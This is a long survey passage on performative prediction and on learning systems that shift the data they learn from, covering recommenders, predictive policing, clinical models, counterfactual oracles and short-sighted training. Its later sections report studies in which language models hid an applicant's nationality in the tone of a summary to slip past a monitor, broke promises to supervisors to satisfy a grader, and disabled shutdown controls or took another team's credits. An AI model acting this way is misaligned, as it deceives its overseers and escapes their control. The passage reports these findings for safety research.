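In the basic framework, the population reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. People's tastes and habits, however, depend on what earlier models showed them. Farina and Perdomo describe a model of this by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, in which the distribution moves only part of the way towards its new position each round:

Dₜ = (1 − α)Dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ).

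If α = 0.2, a fifth of the eventual shift has occurred after one round with a new model, and about two thirds after five rounds. A developer who checked after the first round could seriously underestimate the model's influence.

Most convergence results, with or without memory, assume that the population responds weakly and smoothly. Farina and Perdomo proved one that makes no assumption about the response, for online algorithms, which update the model as each new piece of data arrives. Here, unlike in the maze experiments, regret means the algorithm's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round falls towards zero. For online gradient descent on a convex loss, for example, running a hundred times as many rounds cuts the guaranteed upper bound on average regret to a tenth.

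Such guarantees hold even against an opponent who picks each round's data after seeing the current model. A population that reacts to predictions can't do more damage than that opponent, so the guarantees also apply to it.

The stability applies to a mixture of all T models, from which the institution picks one uniformly at random for each prediction. On the data that results from using the mixture, no single model would have beaten it by more than the average regret, in expectation. Individual models in the mixture, including the last, may not be stable. In environments with memory, the result covers only the sequence of models already deployed and the data that followed.

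Mixtures avoid two obstacles to finding a single stable model. Such a model may not exist, as in the example that flips between 1 and 0. Even when one exists, Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that finding it can be PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1. This is strong evidence that no efficient method works in general.

In the flipping example, a forecaster who retrains on all past outcomes, rather than only the latest, ends up with forecasts close to 1/2, which is also the optimum. In general, the mixture may not be optimal, because the guarantee compares it with other models on the data the mixture produced. Another model might have done much better on the data it would have produced itself.

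### Performative power

How much there is to gain from changing the data depends on how far a firm can move the people it makes predictions about. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this:

P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the set of users, and z(u) is user u's current data, such as hours spent watching a certain kind of video. If the firm took action f, such as deploying a new ranking algorithm, the user's data would become z_f(u). The formula averages the size of the change over all users and takes the largest average that any available action could produce.

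Hardt and colleagues use this to separate learning, in which a firm fits its model to existing data, from steering, in which it also chooses the model for its effect on future data. They proved that a model fitted to past data has a performative risk at most 4L_zP above the optimum, so a firm with little power gains little by steering. In the first coin example, steering lowered the risk from 0.202 to 0.200.

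Performative power depends on the market as well as the algorithm, so a crude ranking rule could have a lot of it on a site that everyone uses. In a simple model in which people change their features to get a favourable decision, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopolist has the most power when it can tailor decisions to each person. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, the power of each can fall to zero. In another of their models, users divide evenly among competing firms. As the number of firms grows, the market approaches a performatively stable point, but firms that collude can steer towards the optimum that a monopolist would choose.

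An investigator can measure a lower limit on performative power without knowing how the firm's algorithm works. Suppose a platform has two display slots and the investigator measures how many clicks an item loses when it moves from the first slot to the second. The platform could make that swap for everyone, so its power is at least the average effect. This assumes that what one user sees does not affect what another user clicks.

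Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, applied the idea to online search. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged participants' search results to imitate updates to the search algorithm, and analysed tens of thousands of clicks. Comparing the arrangements gives the causal effect of position, which ordinary click records can't isolate because search engines already rank results by predicted relevance. The case study was the European Commission's antitrust investigation of Google's comparison shopping service, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*. The experiment measures the immediate effect on clicks, so it can't show how much years of ranking change what people search for.

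### Stable models that do harm

Even a stable and optimal model can be bad for the people it is used on, because the loss usually measures prediction error rather than their welfare. We can illustrate this by adding numbers to van Amsterdam and colleagues' hypothetical radiotherapy clinic. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with treatment and 55% without. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with treatment and 20% without. The clinic has always treated everyone. It trains a model on its records, and the model correctly predicts 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones. The clinic then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

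Survival among the patients with fast-growing tumours drops from 40% to 20%. The clinic retrains, and the new model predicts 20% survival for these patients and 60% for the others. These predictions lead to the same treatment decisions, and so to the same survival rates, which makes the model performatively stable. Its average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the original model when everyone received treatment. No other model used with the same cutoff has a lower performative risk, so it is also performatively optimal. Its error is low partly because outcomes are easier to predict when 80% of a group dies than when 60% does.

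Before retraining, a calibration check (comparing predicted rates with observed ones) would have shown that something had changed, because the original model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survived. Retraining removes this discrepancy but leaves its cause in place.

Hospitals more often check discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. In this example, AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 when the clinic starts using the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that AUC cannot fall if a treatment helps everyone, doctors previously gave it to either everyone or no one, and they now reserve it for patients with a good prognosis.

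The same rise in AUC can result from harm or benefit to patients. It rises because patients with a poor prognosis lose a useful treatment if the clinic had previously treated everyone, or because patients with a good prognosis gain that treatment if it had treated no one. When doctors instead use a model to identify high-risk patients and treat them, successful treatment can lower AUC, and a hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw the model.

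These proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a single deployment without retraining. In numerical experiments with the same set-up, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC held steady or rose even when treatment effects were moderate. Some of the increases exceeded 0.1.

More data of the same kind would not necessarily reveal the mistake. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that such prophecies hinder learning, even when they change only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withhold treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death appears to confirm the prediction but is no evidence about whether the treatment works. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* adds that if a hospital excludes a group of patients from ECMO and the technology then improves, the hospital will not notice the improvement for that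 group because its records no longer include any such patients who received the treatment.

The US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency recommend monitoring medical AI after deployment, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the agencies' guidance focuses on predictive performance. The researchers recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which they would give randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have access.

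## Incentives to cause the shift

A news recommender can change its readers' tastes as a side effect, because people come to like what they often see. It can also change them because training has favoured recommendations that make readers more predictable, which raises the recommender's score. Training can strengthen a change that raises the score, but it doesn't favour making a mere side effect larger.

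Krueger and colleagues use three pairs of terms for this:

- An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise measured performance, and absent if it would not.
- A learning algorithm reveals the incentive if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise the incentive is hidden.
- A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way, and eschews it if it does not.

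The coin example included an incentive to exaggerate the bias, but repeated retraining hid it. Developers often hide incentives deliberately. For example, they keep the final test data out of training because a model would score better if it could memorise the answers.

A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the learner is too small to find the strategy or because another strategy earns more reward. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden. To address this, Krueger and colleagues designed "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its algorithm revealed.

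### Two unit tests

In the supervised test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both have mean 0, and the loss is squared error, so the intended solution is to predict 0 for each. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but drops to 0 on any step that follows a prediction above 0.5 for y₂.

Suppose σ² = 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers has an expected total error of 2 per step. If it predicts slightly more than 0.5 for y₂, its expected error on y₂ rises from 1 to about 1.25, but its error on y₁ falls to zero from the next step onwards. The learner therefore has an incentive to cause the shift. Ordinary gradient descent should hide this incentive, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current step's error, and predicting above 0.5 increases that error.

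The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward on each step.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The experimenters set the learner to maximise only its present reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its later situation.

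Making a learner short-sighted does not reliably stop it from causing shift for gain, even though the shift can only help it in the future. Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests almost every time, but they often failed once the experimenters added a second layer of training.

### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

The second layer was population-based training, a method that developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel and repeats three steps:

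1. Each learner trains in its own copy of the environment for an interval of T steps.
2. The program compares the learners' performance on the last step of the interval. It then overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters.
3. It makes small random changes to the learners' settings but leaves their parameters alone.

The learners themselves are still short-sighted, but the comparison comes after some of their earlier actions have taken effect. In the supervised test, a learner that happens to predict 0.6 for y₂ soon has almost no error on y₁, so it outperforms the others. The program then copies it, without any part of the system having to identify why it did well.

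A commenter on the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes an even simpler case. Suppose an algorithm keeps a model unchanged whenever it succeeds at a task and replaces all its parameters with random ones whenever it fails. Although each update depends only on the current task, a model lasts a long time only if it keeps succeeding, and it can do that partly by making its later tasks easier.

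Krueger and colleagues found more failures with large populations, which are more likely to include an unusual learner that does well, and with short intervals, which allow more rounds of copying. Some learners failed even at T = 1, when the comparison between learners has no longer a time horizon than the learners themselves. This is probably because learners usually repeat their last action, so a cooperator, having just cooperated, normally earns 0, while a defector, having just defected, normally earns −1/2.

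For example, suppose one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 on that step, so the program copies it over one of the others. After two more steps, both defectors face the results of their own defection and earn less than the three remaining cooperators, so the program begins to replace them.

Two further experiments tested which of these explanations was right. When the outer loop was a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that maximised total reward over T steps, learners cooperated only if T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer horizon caused the cooperation.

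The other experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although it was set to ignore future rewards. Because it usually repeated its previous action, its estimates mostly reflected the rewards for doing so, which were −1/2 for defection and 0 for cooperation.

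That failure occurred in 10 of 30 runs overall, and only when the experimenters gave the learner an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this set-up, it always learned to defect. The result is poor evidence of how often ordinary learners will fail, but it shows that ignoring future rewards does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

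A predictor can also come to influence outcomes in other ways. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that a model might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might also start to steer events once it is in use and its predictions can affect them. Hudson counts economic competition as a selection pressure like population-based training. By the same logic, a company that tries several recommenders and keeps the one with the best metrics after a month is running an outer loop, even if it trained each recommender only to predict the next click.

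### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on an article. Readers become more interested in the topic of the top article. They also become more likely to return, especially if that article already interested them. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks.

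The experimenters compared 20 recommenders trained separately with 20 trained as a population, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and made interests change more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left.

The simulation would have produced some shift under any recommender, because its rules make readers' interests follow what they see. The experiment shows that a different training method can increase the shift even when the measure of success stays the same. Population-based training increased the shift among recommenders with an accuracy above about 60%, but below that level it caused less shift than ordinary training. The 60% threshold is specific to this simulation, but a similar pattern elsewhere would make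 tests on weak models falsely reassuring.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with a method they call context swapping. It rotates N learners through N copies of the environment, usually after every step. A learner that sacrifices reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner, a rival in the comparison. If N is larger than T, no learner spends more than one step in the same copy between comparisons. This is an environment-side remedy because it changes where each learner acts but not the reward.

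With context swapping, no Q-learner in the unit tests kept cooperating most of the time, and the unwanted behaviour fell almost to the level of ordinary short-sighted learners. The main exception was a population of ten learners with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, moving recommenders between copies of the site made no significant difference to the speed or size of the shift under population-based training. The copies started with the same readers but then diverged, so the moves took recommenders to audiences that needed different recommendations.

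Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, also point out that swapping learners between copies weakens the incentive without removing it, because each learner returns to the same copy after a full rotation and can still benefit from what it did there. When they reran the simulation, swapping slowed learning at first, and readers' tastes changed less. But the variety of audiences eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and tastes ended up changing more than without swapping.

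### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt change the objective instead. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate attempts to influence it could easily do harm. Their method trains the agent on the reward it would get if its action had no effect on the delicate part.

To calculate this, the designer picks a default action ā and estimates Z_ā, which is how the delicate part would develop if the agent took ā. The designer then scores each action a by the reward that would follow if a had its usual effects on everything else while the delicate part developed as Z_ā. Changing the delicate part can't raise this score, so the agent has no incentive to change it.

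In one illustration of a path-specific objective, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, this agent will take the short way, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

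A penalty for pushing people into rivers would also work here, but someone has to think of it beforehand. A penalty for changing a reader's tastes in the wrong direction is much harder to write, because someone has to decide which tastes are right. Krueger and colleagues note that people's preferences also change for good reasons, such as a sound argument, and a system rewarded instead for preserving preferences would have an incentive to prevent those changes.

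In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, on the view that a site may fairly win loyalty by serving people well. They tried three estimates of how interests would have developed:

- Interests stay as they were at the start.
- Each reader's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.
- Interests change as they would under a recommender that picks articles at random.

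All three reduced the change in interests by similar amounts, lost little accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Loyalty changed as much as before, as intended.

Readers' interests still drifted, however. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing readers the same topics. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to do harm. Stability is hard to prove, though a single counterexample can disprove it.

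To use the method, the designer has to draw up a causal model of the situation, decide which parts of it are delicate and measure them, which is difficult for something like a belief. Estimating Z_ā is also difficult. When effects play out over more than one step, no experiment can determine the path-specific effect without extra assumptions, so the designer needs those assumptions or a good simulation. The agent may also earn much less, as in the example, where it gets 1 instead of 10.

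### Oracles rewarded only for unread answers

A system that only makes predictions influences the world mainly through the people who read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, used this to design a predictor with no incentive to influence events. They define an oracle as an AI system that can only answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

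After the oracle answers, a random event E, called an erasure, occurs with a small probability. If it occurs, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and then scores the prediction. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. The squared error with a minus sign is one such rule. The oracle does best by answering E[F | E], the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. It can gain nothing by manipulating its readers, because it earns nothing whenever it has any.

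*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a diagram of causes and effects. The actual state of the world does not affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people could read a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, which was correct when nobody read the prediction. When people read it, the company earned 7.8.

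A forecaster that retrained on the published results would instead approach 10.5, the only prediction that comes true when people read it. The counterfactual oracle avoids this self-fulfilling forecast, but its published forecasts are wrong. This is useful for some purposes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future dangers want predictions that prove false because someone acts on them.

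Another limit of the design is that the oracle learns only from erasures, so if they occur 1% of the time, it gets one training example for every hundred questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the world model the system uses for planning.

The design also can't answer every kind of question. It can give a useful answer about whether a medical treatment works only if doctors would test the treatment even after an erasure. Users also can't put the question to another oracle when an erasure occurs, because the first oracle could then predict that people would read the second one's answer, and its prediction would no longer describe a world without predictions.

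The same difficulty can arise by accident. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* imagines several groups that each build an oracle to predict the stock market. Unless the groups coordinate their erasures, each oracle learns from outcomes that the others' published forecasts have influenced.

Another approach is to ask what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) applies this to a case like the forecast that flipped between 1 and 0. In its example, a government orders social distancing, which keeps Covid cases low, only if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. No single forecast can be correct, but a pair of forecasts, few cases with distancing and many without it, is correct whatever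 the government does.

However, when someone uses conditional forecasts to choose an action, the forecaster gains a new incentive to steer that choice toward a more predictable outcome. In an example adapted from Hudson, a doctor chooses between two treatments, one that works half the time and one that works a quarter of the time. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports both rates honestly, the doctor picks the better treatment and the forecaster expects a score of −0.69. If it says that the better treatment works only 20% of the time, the doctor picks the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

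Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and subtract from each one's score the average score of the others. Steering the doctor towards a more predictable treatment would raise all their scores, so no forecaster gains by it. Hudson proved that the decision-maker then chooses the best action if every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In a toy experiment, training on this objective also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

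### Short-sighted training for language models

An agent that carries out a task in several steps can shape its own later inputs. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether short-sighted training would stop a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from doing this to earn more reward. In one task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, but the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

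With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality.

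MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an approval score. An overseer sets this score by judging how useful the step will be later, without seeing the result. Models trained this way did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The approval score must not depend on what happens next. When the experimenters based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the trained model learned to pass the nationality to that copy. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest a similar risk if a developer trains several models with MONA and keeps the one that performs best overall, because that selection is also an outer loop.

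MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that only returns the answers a test expects. It also gives up good strategies whose value the overseer can't see, such as a well-known move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a mistake. The MONA team did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

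### Evidence from recent models

In most of these experiments, a learner discovers an incentive through the rewards it receives, but a language model can also learn about one by reading. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the program that scores the model's answers. Some copies read that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others read the reverse.

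The models then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a set of coding tasks, later versions also chose what the grader rewards more often than earlier versions did.

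The experiment suggests that developers can't rely on hiding an incentive from the training algorithm if information about it can reach the model in another way. It concerned beliefs about graders, so it does not show that these models would change their environment to raise a score.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) offered software agents a direct chance to change their environment for gain. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. The shortcuts included disabling the controls that were about to shut down the agent's machine and taking credits from another team's budget.

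The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. The rate was 15.7 percentage points higher when the official procedure could not succeed than in the standard version. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The shortcut's usefulness therefore seems to have mattered more than urgent wording. However, an agent may take a shortcut when the official procedure fails without having planned to gain control of its surroundings.

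## Recommenders and other systems that shape the people they learn from

A recommender learns from people who have already used it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) describes how Twitter ranked tweets in April 2023. Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes, and these predictions determined which tweets appeared near the top. A platform can log how users respond to the tweets they see and train its next model on those responses, but the log can't show how a user would have responded to a tweet that the ranking left out.

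People often call this process a feedback loop, but the term covers three effects: the log can become a biased sample of people who haven't changed, the mix of users can change, or the users' preferences can change.

To see how easily these can be confused, suppose a news site has 100 readers. Fifty of them like politics and click on 40% of the political articles they see. The other fifty prefer sport and click on 10%. If everyone sees the political articles, the average click rate is 25%. The site then installs a new recommender, and a month later the rate is 31%. That could have happened in any of these ways:

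- The recommender now shows political articles to all the politics fans but to only 20 of the sports fans. That gives 22 clicks for every 70 views, though no reader has changed.
- Thirty sports fans have stopped visiting the site. The remaining readers behave as before, and the sum is the same.
- Nobody has left and everyone still sees the articles, but the sports fans have become keener on politics and now click on 23% of them.

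The site can correct a biased log if it knows how likely it was to show each article to each reader. To detect a change in the mix of readers, it has to keep track of those who left. Changed preferences are harder to handle, because the log is an accurate record of the readers and adjusting the data won't restore their earlier tastes.

### Biased records in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where to send officers, who then discover crimes only in the places they visit. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this loop with an urn of coloured balls.

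In a simplified model, a police department sends one officer to either area A or area B each day, aiming to divide patrols in proportion to crime. It keeps an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

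Suppose a visit to either area has a 10% chance of revealing a crime, but the records begin with three crimes in A and one in B. Patrols should be split evenly, but in the model, A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a Beta(3, 1) distribution, whose mean is three quarters. A has a 7 in 8 chance of getting more than half the patrols. The early imbalance can persist because a day spent in A produces no information about B.

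The result is more extreme if the crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, so that B should get 52.4% of patrols. When B has that share of the balls, it produces 54.8% of the new balls, so its share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that this share tends to 100%.

Because the crime rates are so similar, this would take a very long time. Whenever B's records grow by 11%, A's grow by about 10%, so B's would have to grow to roughly 2,000 times their size to halve the ratio of A's records to B's. A police department would be more likely to notice the effect of the lopsided starting records.

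Residents also report crimes, and these enter the records wherever the officer is. The table gives the long-run share of patrols that go to B, calculated with Ensign and colleagues' formulas on the assumption that discoveries and reports both match the true crime rates.

| | Crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B | Crime rates of 10% in A and 20% in B |
|---|---|---|
| Share in proportion to crime | 52.4% | 66.7% |
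| Records of discovered crimes only | 100% | 100% |
| Discovered and reported crimes, weighted equally | 53.6% | 73.2% |

Reports prevent runaway feedback but leave an error. In these examples, the error is larger when the areas differ more, which is also when directing patrols could help more.

Ensign and colleagues correct this by drawing a second ball after each discovery and recording the crime only if the two balls have different colours. If officers go to A 90% of the time, the department discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. When the crime rates are equal, A's new records are proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 and B's to 0.1 × 0.9, so both grow at the same pace. In general, new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, whatever is already in the urn. A department could also keep all the records and weight each one in inverse proportion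 to the chance of a visit, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimates of drug use put the true ratio at only about 1.6 to 1. With the original urn, every patrol eventually went to the first area. With the corrected one, that area's share settled near the right level of 61%. They then filtered the data going into a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. Its predictions, which had varied wildly from run to run, then stayed around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy.

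Like DAgger in imitation learning, this environment-side remedy works against self-caused shift by accounting for how the system's own decisions produced the data. A recommender can use the same method if it records the probability of showing each item. However, every area or item must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot recover data about crimes in a place that officers never visit.

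The correction also assumes that discovered and reported crimes follow the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues point out that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their solution may fail if this assumption is false. Their model also treats crime rates as fixed. If patrols deterred crime or drove it elsewhere, the corrected records would reflect crime rates that the patrols had already changed. Similarly, a perfectly weighted log would show what a recommender's users like now, but not what they would have liked without the recommender.

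### Simulated changes in preferences

If recommendations change what people like, a recommender that plans several steps ahead can benefit from the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. They define it by comparing the policy a recommender has learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the recommender is tampering.

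They trained a recommender by Q-learning on five simulated users, each of whom received 30 political articles. The recommender chose each article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. In the simulation, seeing an article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

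The recommender learned to begin by testing which way a user leaned. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, before switching to the user's own side for about the second half of the session. Showing a right-wing article to the strong-left user lowers expected clicks by 0.3. If 20 articles remain, showing it is worthwhile if it raises the later click rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. The recommender could not polarise the centrist user, and its recommendations closely followed that user's initial preferences.

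Manipulation brought little benefit. A crude program earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to whichever source had done best. Even so, the recommender learned the manipulative strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, and also used that strategy on new simulated users.

The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and use this kind of influence. It doesn't show how strongly real readers react to opposing views, because the experimenters wrote that reaction into the rules. They based it on studies of social media users but simplified it greatly.

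One possible remedy is to reward the recommender according to a fixed model of each user's original tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that this would serve people badly when their tastes changed for reasons unrelated to the recommender. For instance, someone who became interested in politics independently would still see few political articles.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to account for the ways a recommender changes its users' preferences. They train a neural network on logs of what past users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and an assumed rule uses those estimates to predict choices, which the designer can check against the log. The designer can then simulate how preferences would change under a new recommender before deploying it.

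Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted preferences with two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. Their remedy is to change the new recommender's objective so that it rewards engagement under the user's current preferences and also the engagement that the same items would have produced under each baseline. A recommender that has transformed a user's tastes can therefore score well on current preferences but badly on the baselines.

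The table gives the scores of three recommenders in a simulation with 1,000 sessions, where higher is better.

| Recommender | Engagement under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, without baselines in its reward | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, without baselines in its reward | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with baselines in its reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

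The long-term recommender without baselines got the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The short-sighted one moved them in the same direction, but less far. Including the baselines largely prevented these shifts but lowered engagement by about 30% compared with the long-term recommender without them.

The recommenders in the table trained directly on the simulated users. A real designer would have to rely on the network's estimates, which were too favourable to the recommender that manipulated most. The network estimated its score under natural preferences at 2.05, when the true score was −1.09. The network still ranked the recommenders in the right order, and training against its estimates worked almost as well as training on the simulated users.

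All the users in these tests were artificial, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewarded manipulation. They made users choose more predictably when their preferences were in certain regions, so a recommender gained by shifting preferences toward those regions. They also note that real people's preferences depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulated users didn't have.

It is also unclear whether preferences under a random recommender are the right standard, since the penalty also discourages changes that users would welcome. But judging a recommender only by its users' current preferences allows it to change the preferences by which they later evaluate it. Großmann (2026) calls this performative target shift in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*.

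### Field experiments on feeds and videos

There is good evidence that ranking by engagement changes what people see and how they feel about it at the time. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet without knowing which set it came from.

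The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they wanted to see its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18.

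When Milli and colleagues selected the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same, so asking people what they want does not necessarily make a feed less one-sided.

Trivedi and colleagues cite this audit to support the claim that engagement-based recommenders produce polarisation. The audit measured reactions to individual tweets at one point in time, so it can't establish a lasting change. The chronological tweets also don't fully show what Twitter would be like without the algorithm, because the algorithm may already have influenced which accounts people followed and what those accounts posted.

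*Attitudes after a week or a single session*

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether such content changes attitudes by altering what people saw on X (formerly Twitter). The trial took place during the 2024 US election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. Participants installed a browser extension that left their feeds unchanged for three days and could reorder them for the next seven. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties, and the extension treated any post with at least four as divisive.

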